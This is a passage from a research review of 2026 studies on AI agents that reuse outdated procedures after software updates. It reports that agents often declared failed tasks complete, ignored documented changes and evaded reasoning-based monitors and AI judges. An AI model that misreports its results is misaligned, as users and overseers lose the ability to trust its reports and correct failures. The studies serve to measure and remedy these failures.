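| Recording a new path after a failure | 69.3% | 0 | 1,612 J |
| REBASE | 93.8% | 0.20 | 702 J |
| Cloud model for the whole task | 97.5% | 12.57 | 152 J |

With the small model, repair was far better than starting again, but the results cover only the first five attempts after an update. The gap would probably narrow over a longer period, because once the agent has recorded a path that works, it can keep using that path.

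The strong model did best without any stored experience. Compared with it, REBASE saved about 12.4 cloud calls per attempt but failed 3.7 more attempts per hundred, or roughly one additional failure for every 330 calls saved. That may be acceptable for checking the weather but not for paying invoices. The energy figures exclude the cloud servers' consumption. The call counts also seem to exclude the corrections prepared when a release appears, because a variant that relied only on those corrections has a count of zero.

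Replay with checks can also lower success slightly when the app hasn't changed. Bai, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, required evidence before and after every replayed step on a phone. Across five models, this reduced token use by about 80% on average, while success fell by 1 to 4 points. They discuss layout changes, but their measurements don't include any.

Whether repair pays also depends on how often the agent will use the procedure before the next update breaks it. Suppose that a repair costs $R$, a run with the repaired procedure and its checks costs $c$, and working the task out afresh costs $F$ each time. If both ways succeed equally often, repair is cheaper after more than

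$$n = \frac{R}{F-c}$$

runs. If a repair takes 20 model calls, a checked run 2 and a fresh run 12, the two options cost the same after two runs, and repair is cheaper from the third. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, similarly found that maintenance often improves results in larger libraries but doesn't pay off over very short periods.

Stored procedures can save a lot of work when they are used often. In *SkillDroid* (2026), an agent that replayed stored phone procedures used 49% fewer model calls over 150 rounds than one that started each task afresh, and its success rate was 23 points higher. If someone does a task only once a year, the software is likely to be updated before the second run, so working the task out again may take less work than maintaining a procedure for it.

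## Silent changes: why experienced agents stop checking

Old procedures lowered success on GitLab and in phone apps, but those tests don't explain why agents kept following them. Xu and colleagues investigated why in *Experience Rot* (November 2026), using agents that call software tools instead of clicking through screens. A tool call is a structured message, such as a request to create an event with a certain title and start time, and the agent writes the whole message at once.

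### Two versions of the same service

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service. Each has two versions, A and B, which differ in one detail. Some changes affect a name or value. For example, the calendar takes either an end time or a duration, and task priorities run either from "urgent" to "low" or from "p0" to "p3". Other changes keep a number's range but alter its meaning, so priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other, or day 0 is Monday in one and Sunday in the other.

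Real software differs on the same details. Python counts weekdays from Monday, while JavaScript counts them from Sunday. In the to-do service Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some APIs and priority 4 is the highest in others.

Every change in the experiment is silent, meaning the service replies that it has accepted a request even if the request fits only the other version. It ignores fields that its version doesn't have, and it interprets numbers according to its own version. The agent can always search the current documentation. It can also read back the stored values, which appear as plain words such as "Highest" or "Tuesday".

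The three arms of the experiment differ only in what the agent does before the final task: a similar task on the same version, a similar task on the other version, or nothing. An earlier task counts only if the agent succeeded, so outdated experience was always correct when the agent gained it. The experiment tests each change in both directions, from version A to B and from B to A, which rules out the explanation that one version is harder.

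The six models were Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. None is among the strongest current models. Together they made 12,624 runs, including runs that tested the remedies described below.

### Attendees and guests

In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedules an event on version A and lists the participants, Frank and Paul, in a field called `attendees`. The user's next request, for a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin, runs on version B, where the field is called `guests`. The agent's tool definition lists `guests`, but the agent writes `attendees` again. The service ignores the unknown field, replies that it has accepted the request and stores an event with no participants. The agent then tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

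The same model without the earlier task writes `guests`, and Grace and Erin are in the event.

These are the success rates for all six models:

| What changed, and where the agent could find out | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, missing from the documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
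| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

In the first row, the incomplete documentation gives a number's range, such as 1 to 4 for priority, but not which end is highest. The agent learns this only from the user's explanation in the earlier request, so current experience is worth 37 points. The staleness cost of 77 points consists of that lost benefit and 40 points of net harm. With complete documentation, agents do well without experience, so almost all of the staleness cost is net harm.

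Luck accounts for part of the 63%. Without experience, the agents assumed a meaning and succeeded if the running version happened to match. They succeeded every time when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

The 23% is an average across models with very different results. With outdated experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93% of these runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, while none of the other four exceeded 2%. All six used the old meaning in their first attempt, so the two more successful models must have corrected this mistake afterwards.

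One change did no harm. In the mail service, a reply goes by default either to the sender or to everyone, depending on the version. Agents with outdated experience chose the recipients explicitly and succeeded in every run. A changed default affects only agents that rely on it, so in the alarm example, an agent that switched on weekly repetition itself would be unaffected.

### What experience did to checking

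Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first write in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where a number had changed its meaning and the documentation explained the change. Agents with current or outdated experience did so in at most 6% of runs.

The agents were mostly copying their own earlier call, not old documentation. When a field name or structure changed, agents had completed 135 of the 144 earlier tasks without opening the documentation, yet they still repeated the old field in 61% of the final tasks that followed. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that the field `duration_minutes` was no longer in the current definition but used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

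This is hard to detect from the agents' reasoning. The agents mentioned their earlier task about as often when the experience was current (24% of runs) as when it was outdated (25%), so a monitor that looks for such mentions couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Agents could usually fix the mistake once they looked at the result. In 350 runs, agents had outdated experience but complete documentation, with the current fields listed in the tool definition. Their first write still used the old form in 281 of these runs. Agents read back the stored result in 97 of those 281 runs and succeeded in 94. They failed in 183 of the 184 runs where they didn't read it back. In the step model, $r$ was about 0.97 when agents read back the result, but they did so in only about 35% of the runs that began with the old form.

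Agents with outdated experience usually reported their failed runs as done, so the user would seldom have learned of a failure. They did this in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation.

Agents did worse as they gained experience with the old version. They succeeded in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task on that version, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. They almost never consulted the documentation after one success, and never did after ten.

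Xu and colleagues also stored the experience outside the conversation, as a memory file, notes retrieved from that file, or a skill with a reusable script. The final task now depended on something from the earlier one. For example, the user might ask for a meeting with "my review panel" without naming its members again. Compared with current experience, outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 points when it was stored outside the conversation and by 53 points when it stayed in the conversation.

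But agents completed only 3–10% of these tasks without any memory, compared with 47–76% with outdated memory, which still included who was on the panel. Deleting the memory after an update would have helped on GitLab but would have been a mistake here. It is better to separate facts about the user's work from details of the interface, so that an update affects only the interface details.

### Remedies and their placement

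Xu and colleagues then tried to get agents with outdated experience to check. The table shows success and the average number of model calls per task. Agents with current experience need about three calls.

| Added to the final task | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | Not tested | – |
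| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | Not tested | – |
| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | Not tested | – |
| The documentation itself, beside the request | 99% | 2.9 | Not tested | – |
| Instruction to read back the result | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Stored result returned after every write | 79% | 4.6 | Not tested | – |

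Telling agents to read the documentation in the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message) led to worse results than giving no instruction. The agents obeyed the instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. They seem to have treated the first search as sufficient, and one wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search". That search had also put the old version's documentation into the conversation, which may be why success fell below 46%.

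When the same sentence came at the end of the user's request, every agent searched again. There, it could no longer seem like something the agent had already done. Placement also mattered when agents were given the documentation and didn't need to search. They succeeded 99% of the time with the text beside the request and about 54% of the time with it in the system prompt or the tool description. Xu and colleagues did not establish why models give so much more weight to text in the request.

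Placement could also explain part of the update notice's weak effect. The notice was in the tool descriptions, where even the full documentation had little effect. A notice beside the request might work better, but nobody tested that here.

No placement of the instruction helps if the answer isn't in the documentation. When the documentation was incomplete, putting the instruction beside the request again made every agent search, but success hardly changed.

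Read-back is more useful in that case because it shows the agent what happened. The instruction was to compare the stored result with the request before reporting completion, and to correct any mismatch. When the documentation was complete, this instruction worked in the system prompt, where the instruction to read the documentation had failed. A plausible reason is that each read-back checks a different event, so an earlier one can't replace a new one.

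The agents still made the wrong write before correcting it, and the correction may come too late if the write sends an invitation or a payment. The 6.5 and 10.6 calls include the corrections, so a check that finds nothing wrong should take fewer calls, though Xu and colleagues did not measure read-back with current experience. They found that with current experience, putting the instruction beside the request raised the average from 2.9 calls to 3.6.

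A developer can make checking easier by having the service return the stored object after each write. This added no calls when the experience was current, but it is not enough for every agent. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong object and did not write again.

Another option is to include the check in the stored procedure. In one comparison, the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a read-back. The agents copied that step in 84% of runs, and success with the outdated history was 88%, compared with 58% without the step. This suggests that a skill should end with a read-back, although the researchers tested the idea only with histories in the conversation. It also means that studies with tidy, researcher-written histories may underestimate how much outdated experience hurts.

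### Whether real services fail silently

The services in *Experience Rot* accept every outdated request by design, so how widely its results apply depends on how common this behavior is. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong inputs to the live services of 27 companies. One people-search service expects the job level `vp`. When sent `vice_president`, it returned no results and no error. When sent the company size "51-200" instead of "51,200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. The correct format returned 28,417.

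Whether a wrong input produced an error depended on how the company had published its rules. When a machine-readable description listed the permitted values or limits, all 111 wrong inputs produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. But 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked each request against the description before passing it on, so an agent that contacts the services directly may get fewer errors. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid.

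The closest parallel to `attendees` was a small test in which five services each received a field that wasn't in the service's description. One rejected the field and four ignored it.

Agents handled silent failures badly here as well. When a search in the unfamiliar vocabulary returned nothing, twelve models retried with another term in only 11 of 94 runs, and none of the retries worked. In 41% of the runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed. Adding the permitted terms to the machine-readable description reduced failures in the agents' first calls from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

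Silent acceptance happens, but *SilentProbe* can't show how often an update leads to it. Its services were not a random sample, its requests only read data, and its wrong inputs were not left over from an older version.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the version histories of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. Many of these changes were to the wording of a tool's description, which need not break an old call.

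In a test of the effect on agents, an AI model made five rounds of realistic changes to 123 servers. Across 201 tasks, GPT-5.4's average score on a ten-point scale fell from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. An AI judge gave these scores, so the 14% declines for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 don't mean that 14% more tasks failed.

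The agents in this test started afresh on each version, so outdated experience can't explain the decline. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool description let it search by city, and the new one added that another tool could supply station codes. Searching by city would still have worked, but the new wording misled the agent into looking up codes and searching between just two stations. It missed other trains, and its rating fell from a perfect score to 5. The experienced agents in *Experience Rot* failed differently, by overlooking a renamed field.

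Liu and colleagues also tested agents on 50 real older versions, and the agents scored 4–12% lower on these than on the current ones. The researchers take this as confirmation that updates harm agents, but such harm would lower scores on the current versions instead. Perhaps the tasks, which the researchers probably wrote for the current versions, didn't suit the old ones. The test shows that agents are sensitive to version differences, but not that real updates make their work harder.

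### Whether the same happens on a screen

A GUI agent can't type into an `attendees` box that no longer exists. It also gets a new view of the screen after each action, so a renamed or missing control interrupts it before it finishes the form. Screens usually show meanings in words, such as "Tuesday" rather than 2 in a calendar, so a reversed scale is less likely to go unnoticed.

Many applications show the saved item after a change, much like the returned object that raised success to 79%. Some agent programs routinely show the agent the result of its actions. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes one that returns a screenshot of the window 0.8 seconds after each successful mouse or keyboard action, with no extra model call.

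However, the experienced agents often ignored evidence available to them. About half failed even though the tool definition listed the new field. In most runs, the phone agent in *REBASE* likewise found something to click at an outdated step and continued.

Some changes also don't show on the screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) distinguishes what is visible from hidden application state, saved files and running processes, and notes that a saved and an unsaved file may differ by one character in the title bar. A new default in a collapsed part of a form, or a new separator in an exported file, is just as easy to miss.

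Even a correct click can fail silently. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source GUI agents. In 119 of them, the agent did the wrong thing and nothing stopped it. In one case, an agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked "Send", but its own status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

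Renamed and missing controls should therefore do less harm on a screen than in a tool call, while hidden defaults and changed file formats could do as much. In both cases, the size of the losses in *Experience Rot* can't be used to estimate losses for GUI agents, because every final task there involved a change, while most steps in an ordinary GUI task after an update don't.

### False success and checking in GUI agents

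GUI agents also report failed tasks as done even when they have no outdated experience. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) counted such reports on 361 OSWorld tasks. An agent declared 95.5% of its failed tasks complete when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 91.9% with Gemini 3 Flash.

They then added a completion checker. At the start of a task, the agent lists what should be visible on the screen when it has finished. Before it can stop, it must find evidence for each item, and a second AI model must agree. In one task, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. The checker rejected its first attempt because the number was still gray, and its second because the agent had not saved the file.

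The checker reduced false success only slightly, to 91.9% of failures with Sonnet and 86.2% with Gemini. Sonnet's success rate rose from 68.8% to 71.7%. Gemini's rose by 1.4 points with a 100-step limit but fell by 2.9 points with a 50-step limit, perhaps because checking used up steps the agent needed for the task. The checker depends on what the screen shows, so for hidden state it must use a visible substitute, which Han and colleagues acknowledge may be inadequate.

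Asking another model to read the record of a run is an even weaker check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether five AI judges could tell false successes from real ones in customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to rate runs with confident closing messages as successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83, but half of the runs it flagged at a practical setting were false alarms. Neither method checks what the software stored.

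People are better at catching these problems. Yin and colleagues gave people 140 of their browser tasks, with and without the controlled changes to the website. The changes lowered people's success by 10.0 points on a first attempt and 5.7 on a second. Six agents tested on the full set of tasks dropped by an average of 22.9 points. In one run with a forged success message, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop and declared the task finished at the fifth step. Opening the order would have shown that the shop had not recorded the return.

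Those six agents read the page as text. Three others saw only screenshots, and two of those three failed mostly by repeating the same action without progress. A read-back helps little if the agent can't operate the page.

When the screen doesn't show whether a task was done correctly, a checker has to look elsewhere. The checker in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the run. If these are inconclusive, it runs commands or operates the computer itself to find evidence. For an exported file, it could open the file and check the separator.

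Checking every step this way would be slow, and each check can reject a correct step. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) reports that a critic before every step backfires because these false alarms add up over a long task, as wrongly abandoned steps do in the step model. Abrich's alternative checks only the few steps that change stored data or could break a policy, and blocks any it cannot confirm are safe.

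On 52 healthcare administration tasks, this cut silent errors from 32 tasks (61.5%) to one (1.9%). It also cut completed tasks from 20 to six, so the agent left most of the work for a person to finish.
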